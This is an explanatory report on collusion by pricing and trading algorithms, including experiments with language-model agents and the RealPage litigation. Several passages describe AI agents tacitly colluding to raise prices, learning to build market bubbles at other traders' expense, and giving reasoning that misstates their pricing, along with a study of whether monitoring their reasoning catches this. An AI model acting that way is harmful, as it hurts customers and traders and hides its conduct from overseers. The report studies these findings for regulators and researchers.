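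A fast seller could pressure a rival into raising its price. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), one seller commits to a program that undercuts its rival almost immediately if the rival's price is too low. The rival cares only about current profit, so it could never take part in ordinary tacit collusion, but it raises its price to avoid being undercut. Customers can end up worse off than if the two had colluded. This is closer to a threat by one side than to cooperation, and the result is so far theoretical.

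### Why competition law has trouble with tacit collusion

Competition law mostly punishes agreements, and tacit collusion doesn't involve one. As Clark and Ershov explain, a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law in most countries, even if tacit collusion follows.

There are good reasons for the rule. High prices can have innocent causes, and a court that banned them would have to decide the right price. The court would also struggle to decide what to order, since no manager can stop expecting a rival to respond.

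Algorithms weaken the last of these objections, because a program's pricing rule is in its code and a court could order a company to change it. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. But matching a rival's price cut is also part of ordinary competition, and banning it would protect sellers from price cuts. A useful test would have to determine whether the program's responses make undercutting unprofitable.

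The test would also have to copy how the company uses the program. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the information a pricing agent receives, and how often it acts, can decide whether prices end up high. Punishment is difficult too, because a law aimed at the company whose agent leads prices upwards might miss the companies that profit most. In experiments by Lee, the leading agent earned less than most of those that followed.

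Even a law against tacit collusion would not address the harm that arises when some sellers can change prices faster than others. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and co-author, 2022) argues that policymakers have overlooked this harm by concentrating on collusion. One remedy would be to make all sellers set prices at the same time, much as a batch auction handles traders' orders. Western Australia already makes fuel stations fix their prices for 24 hours at a time. That removes the advantage of speed, but David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth still learned to coordinate their prices tacitly.

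### RealPage and shared software

The legal case is stronger when rivals use one company's software and that software pools their private data. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department alleged two kinds of agreement, one to share this information and another to use software that aligned prices. It also objected to "guardrails", rules in the software that tended to push rents up.

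Private data matter because secret discounts are a common way to undercut rivals. A landlord with empty flats can advertise a rent of $2,000 and quietly offer one month free, a discount of 8% over a year. Rivals who see only the advertisement don't respond. If the landlord and its rivals all use software that learns from signed leases, the discount can influence the rents recommended to rivals, so the landlord gains less by offering it.

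RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. The main terms are these:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other private data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to rises and cuts.
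- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

Under the settlement, thousands of landlords can still use the same software, and that software can still read every advertised rent. The settlement therefore ends the pooling of data but leaves available the kind of public information that the German stations had.

Renters brought their own case in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing, as Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports. The court dismissed the case only for the companies that settled, and Realtid says it continues against RealPage, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that it is over. Before the approval, the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In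 re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, stated that the court had not decided who was right. The settlements have changed how landlords use the software, but they did not establish that it was illegal.

### New laws in the United States and older positions in Europe

California and New York have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes it easier for a conspiracy claim to survive the first stage of a lawsuit. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that recommends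 terms based on data collected from several owners.

Neither law covers two sellers who each run their own pricing program and watch each other's public prices. Calvano's simulations have this setup, and many German fuel stations may too.

Official positions in Europe leave a similar gap. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so the company can't escape liability for an illegal agreement by blaming the software, but they do not make independent pricing illegal. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, wanted more evidence before any change in the law. It suggested that, with such evidence, companies might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and the law might extend to the firms that supply the software. A British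 expert panel also said in 2019 that further evidence of tacit coordination might justify a new approach.

However, some European authorities can act without proving an agreement. Britain's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no company has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor concluded that the large cement producers were coordinating and ordered one of them to sell a plant. Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023. These powers suit tacit collusion better than the law on agreements does, though investigations are slow and the authority still has to show that competition isn't working.

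### What carries over to rivalry between firms

The German stations could cooperate at little risk. A station that kept its price high while the other undercut it lost some sales until its next update. Even a station that lost every price war would at worst go bankrupt, and a court would then divide what was left among its creditors. Neither owner had to fear that the other would use a few good months to seize the business by force. The state also published every price, so the stations didn't have to monitor each other themselves.

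The same state can break up the cooperation by changing what the stations must publish, demanding to see their software, or ordering a brand to sell some of its stations. A court can do the same to landlords and their software supplier, and it can fine those who ignore its orders.

AI companies compete under similar protections, so evidence from markets applies fairly well to the prices they charge but less well to how fast they develop AI. A rival's prices are public, but its progress inside the laboratory mostly isn't, and a company that has fallen behind may not be able to catch up by responding quickly.

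Competition authorities could also challenge a pact to slow down, because it is an agreement between competitors. Two companies that each slow down because they expect the other to do the same have made no agreement. A government that wanted such a pact could exempt it from competition law and enforce it.

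## Do pricing agents built on language models collude, and how easily does it break down?

A language model can start setting prices from a page of plain English instructions because it has already learned from a huge amount of text, whereas a Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether these agents also end up with high prices, and most later experiments build on it.

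Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that these tools are too new to have produced much public data, so researchers still rely on simulated markets.

### Two sets of instructions for GPT-4

Fish and colleagues put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano's market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its cost, its own notes from the previous period, and the prices, sales and profits it had seen over the last 100 periods. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that their rival was a program, and did not mention retaliation.

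One experiment tested pricing agents built on language models with two versions of their instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first version also warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The second said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and allowed risky or aggressive experiments. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, with profits close to a monopolist's. The second version's reminder about undercutting doesn't seem to have lowered prices by teaching the agents something new, because agents with the first version also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more.

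The researchers searched the agents' notes for a cause. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and restarted the market from there. Prices ended up substantially higher.

This shows that the notes affect the prices. It is weaker evidence about why prices were high in the original runs, where about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. The agent reads its notes as its own advice, so a planted warning should raise prices regardless of what had kept them high before.

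The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, with the response fading over several periods. This looks like punishment and reward, though a seller that drifted towards its rival's price would respond in a similar way. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of agent facing each other and a switch to the much newer GPT-5.2.

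### Markets with more than one model

Lee gave the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek the same instructions, a shortened version of those that had produced the higher prices. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs of each combination of models. The table shows the profit gain on Calvano's scale, where 100% is the monopoly profit. On the diagonal, all four sellers used the same model. In the other cells, two sellers used one model and two used the other.

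| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| Claude | | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| DeepSeek | | | 24% | −11% |
| GPT | | | | −15% |

The GPT sellers earned little because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05 for a market of this size, and customers stopped buying.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers earned more together than either model did among its own copies, but a market with one seller from each of the four models had a gain of only 2%. Opening prices explain much of this. Gemini agents always started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. A market therefore tended to settle at high prices if it started high and no seller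 cut prices hard in those periods, and DeepSeek cut them hardest. These differences rest on 20 runs each, and only the result for the four-model market is fairly secure once Lee allows for the number of comparisons.

One model, GPT, could also keep prices across a whole market from settling. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of the 100 runs with it.

Agents that had settled on high prices did little to protect them. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and had a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. A rival that stayed slightly cheaper went unpunished for the rest of the run.

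Keppo and colleagues found that a large and a small version of the same DeepSeek model reached almost the same price as two large ones, but took more than twice as long. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two did not settle within 1,000 periods, and the price ended 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning program kept learning. Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's signals. A simpler explanation is that it had trained against a copy of itself, since Calvano's programs also did much worse with new partners.

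### Impatience, hidden prices and extra rivals

The main experiments by Keppo and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each condition. Two agents told to value future profit settled at a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one agent's objective covered only the current period, the average price was 1.62, 10% above the competitive price. When both agents valued future profit but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 7% above the competitive price.

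Their theory explains why hidden prices should matter. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from cooperating, N the competitive profit, and r the chance that the rival detects an undercut. If the rival answers a detected cut by competing from then on, keeping the price high pays when the discount factor is at least

(D − C) / (D − C + r(C − N)).

In the earlier example of two sellers sharing a profit of 10, D is 10, C is 5 and N is 0, so the threshold is 1/(1 + r). It is 0.5 if the rival always detects the cut and 0.67 if it does so half the time. If the rival never detects the cut, no amount of patience is enough to sustain collusion.

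The simulated agent could still have inferred a price cut from its own falling sales. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, it apparently did not. It held its price at 1.60 while the better-informed agent settled at 1.55 and took more of the customers.

How fragile the cooperation is depends on the model. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, prices were 57% above the competitive level when both agents were patient and well informed, 36% above it when one was impatient, and 42% above it when one did not have its rival's prices. These are all large increases, so "fragile" describes the DeepSeek agents better than the GPT-5-mini agents.

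Extra rivals also weakened cooperation, but less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues compared prices in every market with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join, while the monopoly price rises. The last column corrects for this, using the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Price | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
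|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 26% |

With five sellers, prices never met the researchers' test for having settled, which required them all to stay within 5% of each other for 100 periods. The sellers still charged at least 15% more than five competing sellers would, and the lowest of their five prices was 1.51.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in the same kind of market and found that a third seller reduced cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit gain fell from 98% with two sellers to 36% with three, and GPT-5's fell from 56% to 27%. Five of the six smaller, openly available models earned less than competing sellers would. Llama 3.1 did so badly that its sellers must have lost money on average.

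The same model can also behave very differently in different studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gain of 79% in Lee's four-seller market but only 19% in Lee and Park's three-seller market, although more sellers should make cooperation harder. Lee's agents kept notes and saw 20 periods of history, while Lee and Park's saw little more than the last prices and their total profit. Lee also calculated the gain from only the last 50 periods. Such different results make it hard to accept Lee's conclusion that a model's tendency to collude is fixed.

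### How a company connects the model to the market

Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs push the price down almost to cost in this market. Language-model agents that read the raw record of recent prices and chose one price every period kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that read a summary instead, and chose a spread of prices only once every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive price.

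The two designs differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. The second is also much cheaper to run, since one request to the model covers many periods. Sellers of cheap goods may therefore choose it just to save money, and shoppers would benefit.

When agents of the two kinds met, the first could set a high price and the second would learn to sell just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Language models, much like the resetting sellers on Amazon, also raised prices against simple programs that always undercut, because those programs followed them upwards.

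Companies can also let a model improve its own instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had two GPT-5.2 sellers compete in four simulated markets of 30 periods each, then asked a model to review the records and rewrite the instructions for higher profit. After three rounds, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The rewritten instructions also worked in four new markets.

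The rewritten instructions read like ordinary business advice: keep a steady discount to the market leader, avoid matching its price exactly, and retreat after two weak results. An inspector would find little in them that looked like an order to collude. But both sellers received the same instructions, based on both sellers' records, so Tian's experiment is closer to two shops hiring the same consultant than to two rivals learning separately.

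### Can anyone tell from what the agents write?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. To test this approach, Lee and Park compared the causes an agent named in its reasoning, such as a rival's price, with the statistical links in the actual prices. They also checked whether its pricing was as competitive or cooperative as its words.

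Models that reasoned more honestly did not price more competitively. GPT-5's stated reasons best matched the actual causes of its behavior, yet it charged prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, did poorly on that measure but had the best match between what it wrote and what it did, because it wrote about cooperating and then cooperated. Across the three-seller runs, faithfulness and profit gain had a weak positive correlation that could easily be chance.

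Lee and Park reasonably conclude that monitoring the agents' reasoning cannot work as the only safeguard. In their subtitle they go further and claim that it cannot detect collusion at all, but by their own account a reader of the Claude agents' reasoning could have recognised the coordination. Their measure of pricing behaviour is also rough, because it classes a seller that exactly matches a rival's monopoly price as neutral.

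Lee's word counts show that agents' language can be a misleading sign of collusion. The GPT agents almost never used words like "cooperate" or "collude", but their prices drifted above the monopoly level. The DeepSeek agents often described their position as tacit collusion, even in runs that had ended near the competitive price. A regulator would do better to look at the prices first and the agents' reasoning afterwards.

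### Telling agents not to collude

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini in its prompt to avoid collusion, prices in most conditions fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, about 29% below the competitive price and just above the cost of 1.00. A seller charging 1.04 makes 4 cents on each unit, compared with 47 cents under ordinary competition, so a company would have little reason to keep the instruction. The low prices may not reflect normal competition, because the impatient GPT-5-mini agents also sold near cost without the instruction, when a higher price would have earned them more immediately.

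Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested remedies directly and got a different result, according to Lee's summary. They had pairs of agents decide how much of several products to supply. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Both teams tested GPT-5-mini, so the model alone doesn't explain the disagreement, though the wording of the prompt or the type of market might. In either case, outside enforcement does not depend on the goodwill of the company, which writes the prompt and profits from high prices.

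### Reasoning, training or prompt

If these agents cooperated because they understood the consequences of a price war, they should also notice when cooperation loses them money. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Under the demand formula, any one seller could have earned about fifteen times as much in the next period by cutting its price to 1.90.

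These were cheap models with their reasoning turned down, and better ones might not make this mistake. GPT-5.2 kept prices high with its reasoning turned up, which could reflect either strategic thinking or a habit learned in training. Researchers could tell the two apart by applying the stricter test from the Q-learning debate and searching for a plan of price cuts that beats a given agent. Fish and colleagues' method of resetting a market to an earlier point would make this possible, though expensive.

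The prompt clearly matters, but Lee's four models received the same one and produced outcomes ranging from a near-cartel to chaos. Training seems to set most of the starting point, such as a default opening price and a tendency toward stability, and the prompt and available data then move the result up or down. Nobody yet knows what in the training makes agents avoid price wars, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge.

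If cooperation comes mainly from training, rivals who build their systems separately can't count on it. Some pairs of models from different companies did cooperate, including an American model with a Chinese one, but these models have probably learned from much of the same public text, including textbooks on competition. Systems that rivals train in secret, on private data and for different goals, could have much less in common. Even among the DeepSeek agents, a difference in patience or information removed more than half of the price increase.

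A further problem is that the agents in all these experiments were meant to earn profits for their own firm, and a rival's loss was worth nothing to them. In Lee's market each seller earns 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. If detection is certain, the formula above gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.54.

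If each seller also values its rivals' losses, and so subtracts w times their average profit from its own, the threshold becomes (0.14 + 0.12w)/0.26. This is 0.77 when w is 0.5 and 1 when w is 1. At w = 1, a seller cares only about its lead over the others and would always undercut them. The threat of a price war no longer deters it, because a price war costs every seller the same amount and leaves that lead unchanged.

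## Can trading algorithms cooperate with each other and still destabilise the market?

In most of the pricing experiments, sellers who cooperated also kept prices steady. Rivals cooperate when each gives up some immediate gain and all end up better off. A market is stable if a shock to it fades instead of growing. Traders, unlike shops, can earn money when a price swings, so a group of them can cooperate by making it swing. They can also all learn the same habit and end up worse off because of it.

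### Speculators who learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which Q-learning programs act as speculators, traders who learn something about an asset's value before others do. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who ignore new information, and noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value. In slides discussing the paper, Yang (2025) describes the market as a repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

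Informed speculators face much the same problem as two shops. Suppose two of them know a share is worth $10 more than its price. Each million shares they buy raises the price by $1, and all their purchases go through at the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise immediate profit | 3.33 million | $6.67 | $11.1 million |
| Both hold back | 2.5 million | $5.00 | $12.5 million |
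| Only one holds back | 2.5 million and 3.75 million | $6.25 | $9.4 million and $14.1 million |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the programs in the simulation often ended up trading cautiously anyway. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that they came to do so in two ways.

When there is little random trading, the programs learn to cooperate through a price trigger. They can see the price but not each other's orders. If the price rises by $6.25 instead of $5, somebody has bought too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profit. This threat works only if the programs can distinguish excess buying from random trading. An extra $1.25 is obvious when random orders typically move the price by 10 cents, but not when they typically move it by $3. Dou and colleagues also found that this form of cooperation needs a strong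 presence of investors who ignore information.

When there is a lot of random trading, the programs hold back because of a learning error. Suppose random orders push the price up by another $5 just as a program buys 3.75 million shares and its rival buys 2.5 million. The program loses about $4.7 million, whereas it would have broken even by buying 2.5 million. A few results like this give large orders a low score, and the program stops placing them, so it gets no new results that could correct the score. Lucky results do less lasting damage, because a program that overrates large orders keeps placing them and later results correct the score. Large orders also have the widest swings in profit, so programs wrongly discard them most often. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

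Goldstein calls the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, the programs did not end up with collusive profits, presumably because there was too much noise to detect cheating and too little to cause over-pruning. So the dispute over whether pricing programs keep prices high through a threat or a failure to explore may have different answers in different markets.

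In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because he takes it to mean a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about over-pruning, since no program is deterring another. But economists do use "tacit collusion" for the price trigger, and the programs earn higher profits whatever the behaviour is called.

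Other traders pay for those profits. In the example, the price moves two thirds of the way to the share's true value when the speculators compete but only halfway when they cooperate, so other people learn less from it about what the share is worth. Goldstein reports that liquidity falls as well. The market is less informative but not unstable, and in the example cooperation makes the price move less.

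### Speculators who learn to build a bubble

Dou, Goldstein and Ji then gave the programs a planning module, which lets a program take account of how a trade made now will affect the prices it faces later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises this work. A few informed speculators share the market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and with arbitrageurs, who have limited means to correct wrong prices.

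Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $104, and each million shares bought raises the price by $4. The speculators together buy a million shares, raising the price to $104. The trend chasers see the rise and buy another million, raising it to $108. The speculators then sell everything, and the price falls back to $104. They bought at an average of $102 and sold at an average of $106, so they made $4 million, twice what they would have gained by holding the shares. The trend chasers paid an average of $106 for shares worth $104 and lost $2 million.

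The news justified a rise of $4, but the price rose by $8 and then dropped by $4. In slides, Goldstein calls the drop a "crash-like reversal". The same method works in reverse after bad news, when the speculators sell first and then buy back from people who panic.

This is harder to organise than a high shop price, for two reasons that Dou sets out. First, the plan becomes less attractive once it has worked. If two speculators hold half a million shares each when the price reaches $108, the first to sell gets $107 a share on average and the second gets $105. Each therefore wants to sell before the other, and if both expect that, the bubble may never form. Second, punishment is weak if no large bubble forms, probably because dumping shares hurts a rival badly only when the price is far above the shares' true value.

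In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both difficulties without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the trigger that kept the speculators cautious in the earlier market. When trend chasing was strong, they learned to create bubbles and profit from them. Q-learning programs without the planning module did not produce these swings.

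In the crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010, feedback loops mostly hurt traders who had not meant to start them. Here the speculators start the loop because it is profitable, and they gain more from cooperating when the market is more unstable. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports a similar warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that trading bots might learn that volatility can be profitable and act to cause it.

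How often this could happen depends on the other traders. The scheme needs a steady supply of trend chasers, who in reality might change their habits or run out of money after enough losses. It also needs arbitrageurs too weak to sell heavily at $108. These conditions would be easier to find in a small, fashionable share than in the market for US government bonds.

### Investors who all leave a sound fund

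Machines can also settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, replaced the investors in a simulated mutual fund with AI agents. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 decide whether to redeem their share now for 1 or stay until later. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, so each person who leaves costs those who stay. The payoff from staying is

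2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. The table compares this payoff with the certain 1 from redeeming.

| θ | Staying, if nobody else redeems | Staying, if the 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

Below 0.5 an investor should redeem, and above about 0.76 an investor should stay, whatever the others do. In between, an investor does best by doing what the others do. If all stay, each gets more than 1, but if all redeem, nobody gains by staying alone. The researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that they call a market stable when investors act on economic conditions rather than out of fear.

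Thirty Q-learning programs handled this version fairly well. After 500,000 rounds, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above that.

Anand and colleagues then let the fund default. Staying now paid off with probability θ and otherwise returned nothing. The average payoff did not change, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. But the programs now all redeemed when θ was below about 0.85. At that level, staying earns 1.70 on average if everyone stays, and 1.11 even if all the others leave.

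The cause is what psychologists and management researchers call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The over-pruning of large orders works in much the same way. In a fund with θ at 0.8 where all 30 programs have learned to stay, each has a score of about 1.6 for staying and exactly 1 for redeeming, because redeeming always pays 1.

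At the learning rate Anand and colleagues used, each default cuts the score for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, and the program starts to redeem. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but the programs encounter each level of θ thousands of times during training. Once a program starts to redeem, it learns about staying only when it experiments, which by the end of training is less than 1% of the time.

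The error spreads because each program that leaves makes staying less profitable for the rest. If the 29 others have left, the average payoff from staying is 1.05, and a single default lowers a score at that level to below 1. A default also affects every program that stayed, so their scores fall together.

At θ = 0.8 the programs first learned to stay and only later drifted into redeeming, so the fund would have looked stable if the simulation had stopped early. Slower learning delayed the drift, and the slowest learners had hardly begun to redeem when the simulation ended. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the point at which the programs stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2.

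The same kind of error helped the speculators and hurt the fund's investors. In the trading market, the programs wrongly discarded aggressive orders, which harm other speculators, so they earned cartel profits. In the fund, they wrongly discarded staying invested, which helps the other investors. High joint profits among learning programs are therefore weak evidence that the programs would do well together in a different game.

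### Language models that disagree

Anand and colleagues gave 30 separate copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identical instructions and the same choice between redeeming and staying. All of them redeemed when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. The risk of default made almost no difference because the model calculated average payoffs.

The models disagreed at middling levels of θ. When θ is 0.55, staying is better if up to 13 others redeem, and the models almost always worked out this limit correctly. They differed on how many others would redeem. Some stayed because they expected everyone to see that staying was best for the group. Others redeemed because they assumed that the rest would play safe, treated each one's choice as a coin toss, or prepared for the worst case. If 15 of the 30 redeem, each one that stays gets 0.98, whereas each would have got 1.10 if all had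 stayed.

Private information helped the models agree on a method. When each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned that investors with an estimate below some threshold would redeem. At a true θ of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, this time because their estimates differed. Fewer models redeemed when the researchers removed all mention of a fund from the instructions.

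These results are stronger evidence about learning by trial and error than about language models. The researchers tested only one language model, which newer models have since surpassed. It made a single decision with no experience to learn from, while the Q-learning programs had 500,000 rounds. A language model agent that keeps notes on its past losses might also develop a hot stove problem.

### Who gains when machines settle

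Anand and colleagues say that the Q-learning investors coordinate well, meaning only that the programs all do the same thing. The speculators who build a bubble cooperate at the expense of the trend chasers. The investors who run from a sound fund gain nothing from acting alike, and only those who buy the fund's assets at a discount benefit.

The speculators' owners would resist a rule that broke up their scheme, much as exchanges resist batch auctions. The fund investors' owners should welcome a rule that stopped the run, but only if it bound all of them, since each would then be better off.

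### What evidence from real markets would look like

All three studies are simulations. Goldstein explains that researchers cannot yet test the idea on market data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. He thinks the simulations are quite credible guides to real markets because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. However, the researchers still chose the market's participants, its level of noise and the programs' settings.

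Even the number of learning programs in use is unclear. Anand and colleagues write that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure probably covers all automated trading, most of which follows preset rules rather than learning.

If records showed which firms used which programs, researchers could look for signs of each mechanism. If speculators' programs were using price triggers, prices would take longer to reflect news after several informed firms adopted learning programs, just as margins in Germany rose only where both stations had adopted pricing software. Those firms would also trade aggressively for a while after an unusually large price move, then return to caution. With over-pruning, they would trade cautiously without these spells of punishment. The simulations also predict that profits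 would be high in the quietest and the noisiest markets and lower in between, a pattern that few other explanations would produce.

A coordinated bubble would be harder to prove, because prices often overshoot after news. Account records would have to show the same few firms repeatedly buying together before the trend chasers and selling together near the peak. Even then, the firms might have been responding separately to the same information. A better test would be whether they still sold together when they had different information.

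The natural way to study runs on funds is to compare human and AI investors in the same fund. If the hot stove effect is present, learning programs that have encountered more defaults should leave sooner than people do, even when the fund's assets are sound. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on which types of AI investors use and how firms trained them. Without that data, a supervisor who saw a wave of redemptions could not easily tell whether the fund was failing or the programs had just happened to encounter many defaults in training.

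## Would the cooperation seen among pricing algorithms carry over to rival states?

Since the late 1970s, political scientists have used the reasoning behind tacit collusion to explain why hostile states sometimes hold back from exploiting each other. This reasoning works fairly well for disputes that come up often and do limited harm, but badly when one side might destroy the other, because a destroyed rival can't retaliate.

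### How rival states could hold back

Suppose two states have promised not to build a certain weapon. Each year, each either keeps the promise or cheats. The table shows what one state gains in a year.

| | The rival keeps the promise | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| The state cheats | 5 | 1 |

In a single year, this is another prisoner's dilemma. If the game repeats every year, each state can use a trigger strategy like the sellers', keeping its promise until the other cheats. With a discount factor of d, keeping the promise is worth 3 / (1 − d), while cheating is worth 5 now and 1 a year afterwards. Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as cheating if d is at least one half, the same threshold as for the two sellers who shared a profit of 10.

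The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these four payoffs around 1980, when he invited game theorists to enter programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other program's last move. Axelrod's best-known real example is the Western Front in the First World War, where opposing units that faced each other for months often stopped trying to kill each other. They shelled at predictable hours, so that the other side could take cover, and answered any serious attack with a heavier one.

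Like pricing algorithms, the soldiers faced the same opponents every day, saw what those opponents did and could reply within minutes. But the generals on both sides wanted them to fight, and ended many of these truces by ordering raids, which soldiers could not fake as easily as shelling. The soldiers also had little temptation to cheat, because neither unit could have won the war by breaking the truce.

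The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states are more likely to cooperate when each loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. He argued that cooperation is also more likely when defending is easier than attacking, and when a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

States can change some of these conditions. Kenneth Oye, who edited a collection on the subject in the 1980s, suggested splitting a large bargain into small steps. If two states agree to scrap 1,000 missiles each in a single year, one that cheats ends up 1,000 ahead. If they scrap 100 a year and inspect each other before continuing, a cheat can get at most 100 ahead before the other side stops.

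### What sellers have and states often lack

Several conditions help pricing algorithms cooperate, and states meet them only in part.

| Condition | Sellers | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| They meet often | Prices may change many times a day | Patrols and hacking are frequent, major crises rare |
| They see each other's moves | Prices are public | Missile silos show up from space, software doesn't |
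| They can reply quickly | Within minutes or hours | A new weapon may take years to match |
| One bad round does little harm | Some lost sales | Possibly lost territory or a destroyed arsenal |
| There are few rivals | Often two or three | Often two, but allies may join in |
| Neither expects the contest to end | Usually true | Usually true, unless one side expects a decisive win |

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. Cheating in that round brings no punishment, so the threat that kept both sides cooperating in earlier rounds weakens too. A government that expects the first state with far superior AI to dominate all others may treat the years before any state gets that far ahead as the last rounds, even if nobody knows when that will happen.

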